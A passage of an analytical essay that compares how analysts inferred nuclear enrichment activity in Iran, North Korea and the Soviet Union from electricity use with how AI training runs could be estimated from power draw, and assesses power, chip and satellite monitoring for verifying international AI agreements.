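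The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. In *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, Albright and Faragasso (2025) surveyed the damage in high-resolution commercial images and judged that the attacks had set the Iranian programme back significantly. Grossi based his first assessment of Fordow on the force of the bombs and the sensitivity of centrifuges to vibration, rather than on the power supply. Electricity was a better guide to the damage at Natanz because the supply equipment there stood in the open.

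### Restored power as a sign of activity

Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. By November, inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites, but not to Natanz or Fordow. The World Nuclear Association reports that in October Iran declared that the restrictions in its 2015 nuclear agreement with other powers no longer applied. A joint American and Israeli campaign that began on 1 March 2026 hit some of Iran's nuclear sites again.

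Without inspectors in the halls, a repaired substation at Natanz would be one of the few signs of renewed work that a satellite could see. A plant with thousands of centrifuges would need large transformers, which are hard to move unnoticed. If the substation is still in ruins, Iran is probably not running the main hall near its former scale.

Repairs to the site's power supply would be weaker evidence that enrichment had resumed, because clearing a damaged underground hall requires lights, pumps and ventilation, and the rest of the site needs power too. At Lanzhou, American analysts saw transformers being installed beside a diffusion plant but still misjudged when it began to run.

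The absence of transformers would not rule out a small operation either. At the higher estimate of 400 watts per machine, a 1 MW diesel generator could run 2,500 IR-1 centrifuges. Iran could put the generator in a tunnel, although the exhaust and fuel deliveries might attract attention.

Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium makes the problem worse. The IAEA estimated it at about 440 kg just before the June 2025 attacks, and inspectors had not been able to check it by that November. In a closely matching case in Boyer's slides, which starts with uranium enriched to 54%, producing the material for one bomb takes only 156 SWU, about 3% of the work needed from natural uranium. Machines like the P-2, which use about 350 kWh per SWU, would need about 55,000 kWh to do this. Over a year, that averages 6 kW, about as much as five American homes use. To finish in a month, a plant would need about 76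 kW.

Analysts looking for such a plant have paid particular attention to a mountain just south of Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022) describes a tunnel complex that Iran was building there to replace a centrifuge assembly plant destroyed in July 2020. The institute thought the tunnels might also hold a small enrichment plant with advanced centrifuges. Satellite images showed that work there continued after the June 2025 attacks.

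A new power line to the mountain would not show whether the site was a centrifuge assembly plant or an enrichment plant, because a few hundred kilowatts would be enough for either. An assembly plant needs electricity for its tools, test stands and air conditioning, and both kinds of plant need ventilation underground.

### North Korea

Electricity use did not expose North Korea's centrifuges either. Kemp dates the start of the programme to around 1984 and says North Korea itself revealed it 26 years later, during diplomacy. In November 2010 it invited the American metallurgist Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, to its nuclear centre at Yongbyon and showed him a modern centrifuge hall. His hosts told him the hall held 2,000 machines and could do 8,000 SWU a year, which would be enough for about one and a half bombs.

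Satellites had photographed Yongbyon for decades. North Korea had put the centrifuges in a building it had previously used to make reactor fuel, and IAEA inspectors had been at the site until April 2009. Analysts could see the building's new blue roof in satellite images, but not the machines under it. At 200 watts each, the centrifuges would have drawn 400 kW in total, which would hardly have stood out at a site with a reactor, laboratories and workshops.

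Outside analysts have disagreed for longer about Kangson, a site near Pyongyang that American researchers publicly identified in 2018 as a suspected enrichment plant. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, argued in 2020 that it looked more like a workshop for making centrifuge parts. Measuring its electricity use would probably not have settled this, because a machine shop in a building of that size could easily use as much power as a few thousand centrifuges.

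As at Yongbyon, the best evidence came from North Korea itself. In September 2024, state media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, walking between rows of centrifuges at an unnamed plant. In November, Grossi said the hall pictured was consistent with the layout of the main building at Kangson.

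## How much power an AI training run needs as chips improve

North Korea's hall of 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon would have needed about 400 kW. The largest AI data centre can supply its computers with about 1,037 MW, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Charles Reeves's estimate for the whole enrichment complex at Verkh-Neyvinsk was about the same, at 1,000 MW. A given amount of AI training takes less electricity every year, just as enrichment took less after the switch to centrifuges. The largest sites are still growing because developers keep doing more training and serving more users.

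### From operations to megawatts

Developers train a language model by having it predict pieces of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. The total number of multiplications and additions this takes is called the model's training compute. It is about 10^26 for recent leading models, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) do the arithmetic, using electricity to switch transistors and move data. Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, and the site uses more electricity to remove it.

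The energy for a training run is

energy = training compute ÷ operations per joule actually achieved.

A joule is the energy used by drawing one watt for one second, so operations per joule equal the operations each chip completes per second divided by the watts the site draws for that chip, including its share of the power for cooling, networking and other equipment. The average power is the run's total energy use divided by its length.

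Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations, each chip achieves 4×10^14 operations per second, and the site draws 1.4 kW per chip. That is about 2.9×10^11 operations per joule, so the run uses 3.5×10^14 joules, or 97 GWh, which is about as much electricity as 9,000 American households use in a year. Completing the run in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips and an average of 45 MW.

These assumptions roughly fit NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives its peak efficiency as 1.4×10^12 operations a second per watt. At its rated 700 W, the chip could do almost 10^15 operations a second, so the speed in the example is about 40% of the peak. Meta's Llama 3.1 provides a check on the example. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8×10^25 operations and drew 22 MW. At the efficiency in the example,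 that run would have lasted about 70 days, which is plausible.

An outsider who sees only the 45 MW would have to guess several things to estimate the training compute. Chip types differ greatly in efficiency. Chips also spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so the share of peak speed they achieve depends on the developer's engineering. If that share fell from 40% to 20% and the power stayed the same, the run would use twice as much energy.

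Numerical precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Using 8 bits instead of 16 lets the chip do arithmetic faster and with less energy, but rounding errors can spoil the training if the developer isn't careful.

Spreading a training run over a longer period lowers its average power but not its total energy. The same 97 GWh would average 135 MW over 30 days or 11 MW over a year, and the longer run would need fewer chips. Similarly, a smaller enrichment plant can produce the same amount of enriched uranium if it runs for longer.

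The allowance for overhead is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the GPUs' share of power in AI data centres at about 40%. If an H100 ran at its full 700 W and used 40% of the site's power, the site would draw 1.75 kW per chip. The run would then need about 122 GWh, or 56 MW for 90 days.

Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs.

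### The same run on the newest chips

NVIDIA's newest system on sale in late 2026 is Vera Rubin, which puts 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the system brought in $20 billion in revenue in its first quarter.

NVIDIA lists the peak training speed of each Rubin GPU as 4×10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, 17.5×10^15 at 8 bits and 35×10^15 at 4 bits. It expects a 100 MW site to hold 40,000 of them, or 2.5 kW each including overhead. Training may need more. In the documentation for its power management system, NVIDIA rates a full rack at 227 kW, or 3.15 kW per GPU before cooling, and notes that training leaves less spare power than answering users' requests. Adding 20% for cooling gives 3.8 kW per GPU.

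The table repeats the example at 40% of peak speed. The lower figure in each range assumes 2.5 kW per Rubin GPU and the higher one 3.8 kW.

| Chip and precision | Chips for 90 days | Energy | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16 bits | 32,000 | 97 GWh | 45 MW |
| Rubin, 16 bits | 8,000 | 43–66 GWh | 20–30 MW |
| Rubin, 8 bits | 1,800 | 10–15 GWh | 4.6–6.9 MW |
| Rubin, 4 bits | 900 | 5–7.5 GWh | 2.3–3.5 MW |

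An analyst who knew that a site used Rubin chips but didn't know the precision could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly nine. That is a larger error than for Soviet diffusion plants, whose output an analyst could have overestimated about fourfold by assuming they were as efficient as American ones.

The 8-bit and 4-bit rows probably understate the power needed, because developers usually keep some of the calculation at higher precision and faster arithmetic does not speed up data transfer. At 20% of peak, the 8-bit run would need 9 to 14 MW, still far less than the H100 run.

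Most of the improvement comes from lower precision. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), NVIDIA doubled the width of the Rubin chip's arithmetic units only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor, Blackwell, at those precisions, but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits. It also draws 1,800 to 2,300 W, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 W for Blackwell. Its efficiency at 16 bits is therefore about the same as Blackwell's, and may be slightly lower.

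Measured training speeds also show a smaller gain than the headline figures. On MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times standard training tasks, NVIDIA (2026) reports that Vera Rubin is up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra, an improved Blackwell. If the comparison used equal numbers of chips and Blackwell Ultra drew 1,400 W, Rubin did at most 1.2 to 1.6 times as much training per joule.

NVIDIA also projects that Rubin can train one very large model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell would need. Each Rubin GPU draws more power, so the electricity saving would be a little over half rather than three-quarters.

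### How fast chips and training methods improve

In October 2024, Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic had risen by about 40% a year, doubling every two years. At that precision, Rubin's peak efficiency is only about 25 to 60% higher than the H100's, although the H100 came out four years earlier. Growth of 40% a year would have made Rubin nearly four times as efficient as the H100. Either the trend has slowed or, more likely, chip designers have focused on lower precision.

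Data centres suggest a similar overall rate. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, and Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity has doubled every seven. Power capacity has therefore grown about 2.3 times a year and computing capacity about 3.3 times, so computing per watt has grown by roughly 43% a year. This is only a rough check, because the record sites used different chips and the result depends on how one converts their speeds to a common measure.

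Developers also find ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations, such as better network designs and better training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study estimating that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the means to restrain AI, gives a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

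One reason for the spread is that researchers have to define a fixed level of ability before they can measure how much compute it takes to reach it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on one capability scale and looks for later models that match earlier ones with less training compute. It also measures how much capability rises each year for a fixed amount of compute, with results ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units and a median of about 0.4.

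DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, did better than OpenAI's original GPT-4 on most standard tests, with about a sixth of the training compute and a seventh of the power. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1×10^25 operations and drew 19 MW. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4×10^24 operations and drew 2.7 MW. Between the two releases, the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 2.8 a year, although one pair of models cannot establish a trend.

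The savings may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older network design with the transformer and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes save proportionally more in larger runs. If this is right, part of the apparent yearly progress came from runs getting larger, and a developer with a small cluster would save less.

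### Comparing the pace with centrifuges

Replacing diffusion with modern centrifuges cut the electricity per unit of enrichment by a factor of roughly 25 to 50. The table shows how long AI training would take to achieve the same reduction at different yearly rates of improvement. The second row uses Epoch AI's estimate that, over ten years, better hardware cut the power needed for a given amount of training compute by a factor of 12, and lower numerical precision cut it by a further factor of 8. The other rows assume that chips improve by 40% a year and leave out any separate gain from precision.

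| Source of improvement | Gain per year | Years to reach 25-fold | Years to reach 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1.4× | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Chips and lower precision | 1.6× | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| Chips, and methods at 2× a year | 2.8× | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Chips, and methods at 3× a year | 4.2× | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Chips, and methods at 6× a year | 8.4× | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Chips, and methods at 60× a year | 84× | 0.7 | 0.9 |

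Better chips alone would take about a decade to cut the power needed for a training run by as much as the centrifuge cut the power needed for enrichment. Better chips and training methods together would probably take two to four years. The last row relies on an extreme estimate that is unlikely to hold for long or for every ability.

Enrichment technology changed more slowly than AI chips. The Soviet Union was still using diffusion machines more than thirty years after its first centrifuge plant started. The centrifuge available to the Oak Ridge engineers in 1960 needed roughly 60 to 75 times as much electricity per SWU as centrifuges do now, but that is an average improvement of only 6 or 7% a year from 1960 to 2026.

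Better chips, like better centrifuges, do the same work with less electricity. Better training methods also reduce the computation a training run needs. Enrichment engineers can't make an equivalent reduction, because a bomb's worth of HEU takes the same separative work in any machine, given the same feed and tails.

AI developers can start with a trained model, much as an enrichment plant can start with partly enriched uranium. Epoch AI lists a training power draw of 2.6 MW for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 43 kW for Phi-4-Reasoning, a further-trained version released five months later. Training Phi-4 used almost all the compute behind Phi-4-Reasoning, so the 43 kW figure gives almost no idea of how much computing the later model depended on.

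### Lower prices and lower energy use

The price of AI can fall faster than its energy use because, as Ostrovsky notes, energy costs little compared with hardware. At an assumed 7 cents per kWh, the electricity for the H100 run would cost about $7 million. If the 32,000 chips cost $25,000 each and lasted four years, 90 days of their use would cost about $50 million. Cheaper chips could therefore cut the price of the run considerably without reducing its electricity use.

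Many published efficiency figures also describe using models rather than training them. NVIDIA advertises that Vera Rubin can produce text at a tenth of Blackwell's cost and can produce up to ten times as much per megawatt, but neither figure applies to a training run. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* likewise describes a rapid fall in the power needed per AI task, but projects that the total power used by AI data centres will triple by 2030 as people use AI more and for heavier tasks.

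### Smaller runs and the largest runs

How much power a run will need in a few years depends on what stays fixed. The next table starts with a 90-day run that needs 45 MW and assumes chips improve by 40% a year.

| What stays fixed | Now | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 45 MW | 32 MW | 16 MW | 8.4 MW |
| Ability, with methods at 2× a year | 45 MW | 16 MW | 2 MW | 260 kW |
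| Ability, with methods at 6× a year | 45 MW | 5.4 MW | 76 kW | 1 kW |

The final 1 kW would run about one H100, without much overhead. *The Closing Window* concludes that in a similar case, where a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through its computing power would probably become infeasible. But the 1 kW figure assumes five more years of very fast progress, and it applies that rate to ever smaller runs, where *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives reason to expect smaller savings.

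Even much smaller improvements in chips would make a run hard to notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without clear visual signs. The 45 MW run is just below that range.

Epoch AI estimates that the power needed to train leading models has grown 2.1-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.2), even as chips have improved. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and more efficient hardware, lower-precision arithmetic and longer runs have offset roughly half of that growth. Longer runs reduce the power needed but not the energy used, so energy per run has grown faster than power, at about 2.5-fold a year on these figures.

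Developers have used the gains in chip efficiency to train larger models, because larger models have been more capable and attracted more customers. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took 3.1×10^23 operations and 4.8 MW. Training Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, took over 1,100 times as many operations but 23 times as much power, about 110 MW.

At Verkh-Neyvinsk, by contrast, demand for enrichment grew more slowly than efficiency, so the site probably used less electricity even as its capacity rose. Demand for training compute has so far had no comparable limit.

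The largest known training run as of August 2026 still drew just over 100 MW, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*. If power had kept growing 2.1-fold a year after Grok 3, the largest run would have drawn more than 300 MW by then. Developers may have run into limits or spent more of their computing on other work, or they may have trained larger models without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate the power.

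Data centres are easier to follow because they need so much land and cooling equipment. In Epoch AI's ranking, the 1,037 MW site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, is followed by xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 MW in Wisconsin in 2028. Epoch AI's estimates are of capacity rather than actual use, and they are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

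These sites do many jobs at once, so their capacity doesn't show how much power a single run uses. Cooling and other overhead would bring New Carlisle's total to about 1,240 MW. If the whole site worked on the 10^26-operation run at the efficiency in the first example, the run would take just over three days.

In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest single training runs would draw 4,000 to 16,000 MW in 2030. The forecast assumes that developers keep increasing training compute much faster than efficiency improves. If they instead kept training compute at its 2026 level and runs the same length, efficiency gains of 40% a year would halve the power needed for the largest runs about every two years.

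## What the enrichment record implies for checking AI agreements by power use

Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would limit the computing used to train an AI model, or would let governments supervise the largest training runs. Rival states would probably sign one only if each could detect cheating by the other. Many of the proposals would use electricity consumption as evidence, as the CIA did in the Urals, but they differ on how much it could show.

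### What the proposals would use power for

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Five would monitor power use to look for hidden data centres, six would use satellites, and none relies on electricity alone.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among the methods a state can use without the other side's permission. Analysts would get grid data through spies or take their own measurements, estimate the number of operations from the energy reaching a data centre, and judge whether the site was larger than the agreement allowed. American analysts estimated the enriched uranium produced by Soviet diffusion plants in much the same way. Wasil and colleagues thought such coarse measurements might catch only large violations.

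*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the meters inside data centres that a state has declared. Trusted computers would rerun samples of the declared work, and the meters would help show whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done. The paper relies mainly on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies to find undeclared data centres, and treats satellite images and public information as weaker supplements.

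In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose comparing a state's list of data centres with its power infrastructure to see whether it left any out. They point out that a detailed map of the grid would also be valuable to an enemy. A secure computer could compare the two sides' information without showing either side the other's, but each might still learn something from the results.

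In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) of Uppsala University studied 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. They propose a global network that would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. An anomaly could trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to accuse another. The paper does not estimate how small an anomaly the network could detect.

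### The smallest data centre outsiders would notice

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres down to about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment at a 1 MW site resembles that of a hospital or hotel.

This estimate relies largely on one test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Searching a whole country is harder than classifying chosen images, so the 10 MW threshold may be optimistic for public researchers, though intelligence agencies may do better.

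The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a covert data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 10^26-operation run in the earlier example would take an H100 count in this range. On Rubin chips at 8-bit precision, it would fall below the 10 MW mark even without concealment.

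*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers much smaller clusters, assuming that inspectors have data from the grid and from customers' meters. Sixteen H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 American homes. Only 16% of commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW, and very few use power as steadily as a training cluster. A typical business's average load is about half its peak.

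Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, six had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month. If that share held for the roughly 492,000 American buildings of this size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit, compared with the roughly 30,000 inspections the American workplace safety agency carries out each year.

Utilities have already found loads this small. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh a year at some 4,000 sites, each using roughly 20 to 40 kW. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This comparison finds only unmetered electricity, so a data centre that pays its bills would have to be identified in some other way, such as by its steady load.

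A centrifuge plant for one bomb a year, drawing 30 to 60 kW day and night, might stand out to its own utility in the same way, but foreign analysts never had the utility's meter data. Parshall's method depends on accurate readings. A government could use it to catch a company breaking the rules, but a government that was itself cheating could withhold or falsify the readings. In the Soviet Union, Iraq and Iran, the government itself was hiding the plant.

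### Testing the comparison with enrichment

The comparison with enrichment works best for the largest training runs. They draw tens to hundreds of megawatts at fixed sites for weeks or months, as diffusion plants did for years. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls a large run "a reasonably visible industrial event" that produces evidence before the model is finished. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that computing hardware is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it needs so much space and equipment.

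Large data centres are common, whereas the Soviet Union had only four diffusion plants. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. In the 1950s, a closed Soviet city that used hundreds of megawatts for no visible reason was suspicious, but a similar load today may well come from an ordinary data centre.

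The number of data centres matters less if inspectors can visit them. Checking a thousand known data centres is a lot of work, but the IAEA already monitors more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The number is a much bigger problem for an analyst who has only satellite images, because a load then has a thousand plausible explanations.

Power use also shows little about what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues (2025) wrote that even detailed readings from inside a data centre could not reliably identify the work when no one had tried to disguise it. There has been some progress since. Parshall reports that Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) could tell training from answering users' requests by the rhythm of a facility's power use.

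Monitoring power use would help enforce a ban on all training, but it would not distinguish a permitted model from a forbidden one, just as it does not distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material at a centrifuge plant. Inspectors can take dust samples at a centrifuge plant, but at a data centre they would need records from the chips or the network. The data centre's owner may also not be the one using the chips. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, warns that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it.

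Chip makers publish the speed and power rating of their products, while American analysts never had reliable figures for Soviet barriers. This gives analysts of AI sites an advantage, but a smaller one than it seems, because they may know which chips a site uses and still not know the numerical precision of the chips' calculations.

Published specifications are more useful for setting an upper limit on computation. At 2.5 kW per chip, a 10 MW site could run 4,000 Rubin chips. Running at full 4-bit speed for 90 days, they would do about 10^27 operations. No real training run comes close to full speed, so the true figure would be much lower. An inspector could show that a site had not exceeded that total without knowing anything about its software. This works only if the inspector knows which chips are there, and a state could make chips whose specifications it keeps secret.

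Developers can spread a training run over many sites. Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that this will reduce efficiency only slightly. Enrichment can be divided too, and Angarsk sent its product to other Soviet plants, which finished the enrichment. But uranium has to be physically transported between plants, while data centres can exchange model updates over a network.

Spreading the work makes each site harder to notice but gives inspectors more sites to find. Parshall considers clusters of 16 H100s whose power use is hidden within a larger load, and asks how many random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. The table gives the results for clusters limited only by their computing speed.

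| Training run | Clusters needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year if clusters can hide in much larger loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 13 | about 24,000 | about 40,000 |
| 10^26 operations | 131 | about 2,600 | about 6,700 |
| 10^27 operations | 1,313 | about 270 | about 800 |

A very large run spread this thinly is easy to catch, because inspectors need to find only one of more than a thousand clusters. A smaller run is much harder to catch. The figures also depend on inspectors always finding the cluster when they visit the right place.

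A treaty could also give inspectors access that spies never had. Reeves worked from a censored photograph and trade journals, but inspectors could read a meter at the site. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that almost every state has agreed to disclose where its nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Data centres seem no more sensitive than those bases.

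Daley is less optimistic because the information that reassures one side can reveal too much about the other. A record of power use and chip activity might show how quickly a state could expand its computing in a crisis, or how a laboratory organises its work. States that fear this will restrict the data, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads their rivals to demand more access.

In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Neither number came from seismologists. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

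### Meters at declared sites

In the enrichment record, analysts learned far more from electricity use about plants they already knew of than about hidden ones. American analysts measured the electricity supply to Verkh-Neyvinsk once they knew where the plant was, but they missed the plant at Tarmiya. Grid data would therefore be most useful for checking declared data centres, and the Uppsala proposal is probably too ambitious if its network is also meant to expose a state's secret ones.

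Even at a declared site, a forbidden run could be a small part of the total power use. The 45 MW run in the earlier example would be less than 4% of the 1,240 MW that New Carlisle, the largest AI data centre, can draw. The better billing meters could register a difference that size, because they are accurate to within 0.1 to 0.5%, or about 1 to 6 MW at New Carlisle. But inspectors would also need to know, to within a few percent, how much power the declared work should have used. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

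The readings would also have to be frequent, because all of New Carlisle could finish that run in just over three days. A monthly total would show nothing unusual, since the site might have used as much electricity for permitted work. Daley warns that learning of a run after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". By contrast, inspectors at a diffusion plant would have had about a year to notice a switch to bomb material.

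Inspectors would have to revise their efficiency figure whenever the equipment changed. A data centre could replace its chips without changing its roof or its power line, much as the Soviets put centrifuges into old diffusion buildings. If it replaced H100s running at 16 bits with Rubin chips running at 8 bits and drew the same power, it could do 6.5 to 10 times as much training.

An agreement could require operators to report new chips before installing them. Inspectors could then run a standard training task on the chips and measure how many operations they do per joule. They would have to repeat this test often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

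They also expect that it will be hard to hire people who could do this work. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Power readings would be much easier to interpret if an agreement stopped training altogether. The technical tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a December 2026 survey of the field by David (in Somerville), a LessWrong writer who is not a specialist. A treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

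A data centre that is switched off should draw very little power and give off very little heat, so inspectors could tell that it was idle without knowing its chips, numerical precision or software. American analysts correctly made a similar judgement about the Lanzhou plant in 1959. The disadvantage is that a shutdown would also stop all the permitted work at the site.

### Limits in megawatts, operations or chips

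Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set numerical limits in total operations, operations per second or numbers of chips. None of the four uses megawatts. Their thresholds for banning a training run differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table shows the average power a 90-day run at each threshold would need, under the same assumptions as the earlier example.

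| Banned above | H100 chips, 16 bits | Rubin chips, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 450 kW | 46–69 kW |
| 10^25 operations | 4.5 MW | 460–690 kW |
| 10^27 operations | 450 MW | 46–69 MW |

Only a run at the highest limit would need more than the 10 MW that satellites can reliably detect, so outsiders who rely on observing power and cooling equipment could not enforce the stricter limits.

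The main advantage of a limit in megawatts is that outsiders can check it at large sites without any access. But it would soon be out of date. A 10 MW site with H100s can do about 2.2×10^25 operations in 90 days, while one with Rubin chips at 8 bits can do 1.4 to 2.2×10^26. If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the limit would have to fall by 29% a year to keep allowing the same amount of training. It would also restrict ordinary services that use a lot of electricity.

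A limit on the number of computing operations does not change when chips improve, and it is closer to what the agreement is meant to control. But outsiders cannot see operations, so checking the limit depends on records from the chips or on inspectors who can rerun the work. Better training methods also weaken the limit. If the computing needed for a given ability halves each year, a developer who stays just under the limit could match today's forbidden models within a year or two.

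Daley adds that letting a finished model work longer on each question can give it new abilities without further training, so no limit on training operations would cover those gains.

Inspectors can count chips, and sellers keep records of them. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, would require registration of clusters more powerful than 16 H100s. At the speed in the earlier example, 16 H100s would take five years to do 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for a banned run. Unregistered clusters that comply with the rule would therefore be poorly suited to banned runs, unless someone secretly combined many of them.

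A limit on chips needs a way to convert one chip model into another. Four Rubin chips are about as fast as 16 H100s at 16-bit precision and as fast as 35 at 8-bit precision, so an agreement would have to say which precision counts.

| Unit of the limit | Who can check it | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Megawatts | Outsiders at large sites, or inspectors with meters | Better chips and better training methods |
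| Operations | Inspectors with access to records or chips | Better training methods |
| Number of chips | Inspectors, with help from sales records | Better chips, unless the limit converts between models, and better training methods |

Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement avoided the problem of a power limit by limiting centrifuges and material instead. It allowed Iran to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride. Inspectors could count the machines and weigh and test the material. Specifying the model also kept Iran from switching to faster centrifuges while staying within the permitted number.

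For AI, it seems best to set the main limit in computing operations and enforce it through a register of chips, using power readings to check that operators' reports are plausible. The parties would still need to lower the limit regularly as training methods improve. Each time they did, smaller data centres would be able to exceed it, and power readings would be less useful for finding them.

### Chip sales and staff

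The makers of the most advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, which gives inspectors of AI agreements an advantage that nuclear inspectors lack. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

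Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but its catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the total. Knowing a chip's owner does not reveal its location. Better records and investigation could account for many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million might remain untraced.

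The AI Futures Project, a research group that proposed a US–China agreement in *AI 2040*, is more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly from sales records. The remaining 1.5% of the 20.2 million total would be about 300,000 chips. If they were as fast as H100s, they could carry out nine simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations. Sales records would leave far fewer chips for cheating, but even a very good search would miss enough for a serious violation.

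People may reveal what meters and satellites miss, as defectors from the Soviet Union and Iraq did. Parshall estimates that a cluster of 16 chips needs about one hands-on repair a year, so a run spread over 130 clusters would occupy at least one or two technicians full time. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something odd.

A single small data centre would employ fewer people, so there would be fewer chances for a leak. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes could start with relatively little preparation, but that their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Harack and colleagues add that a state could give secret work only to people it trusts, or keep the people doing it away from inspectors.

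Because any one source can fail, the IAEA compares what states report with what its inspectors find and with outside information such as news and trade data. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) thinks independent researchers could soon build a public database of information about AI development for the same purpose. Mandatory inventories of the hardware in each data centre would be more useful for catching missing chips, but no international body can yet require them.

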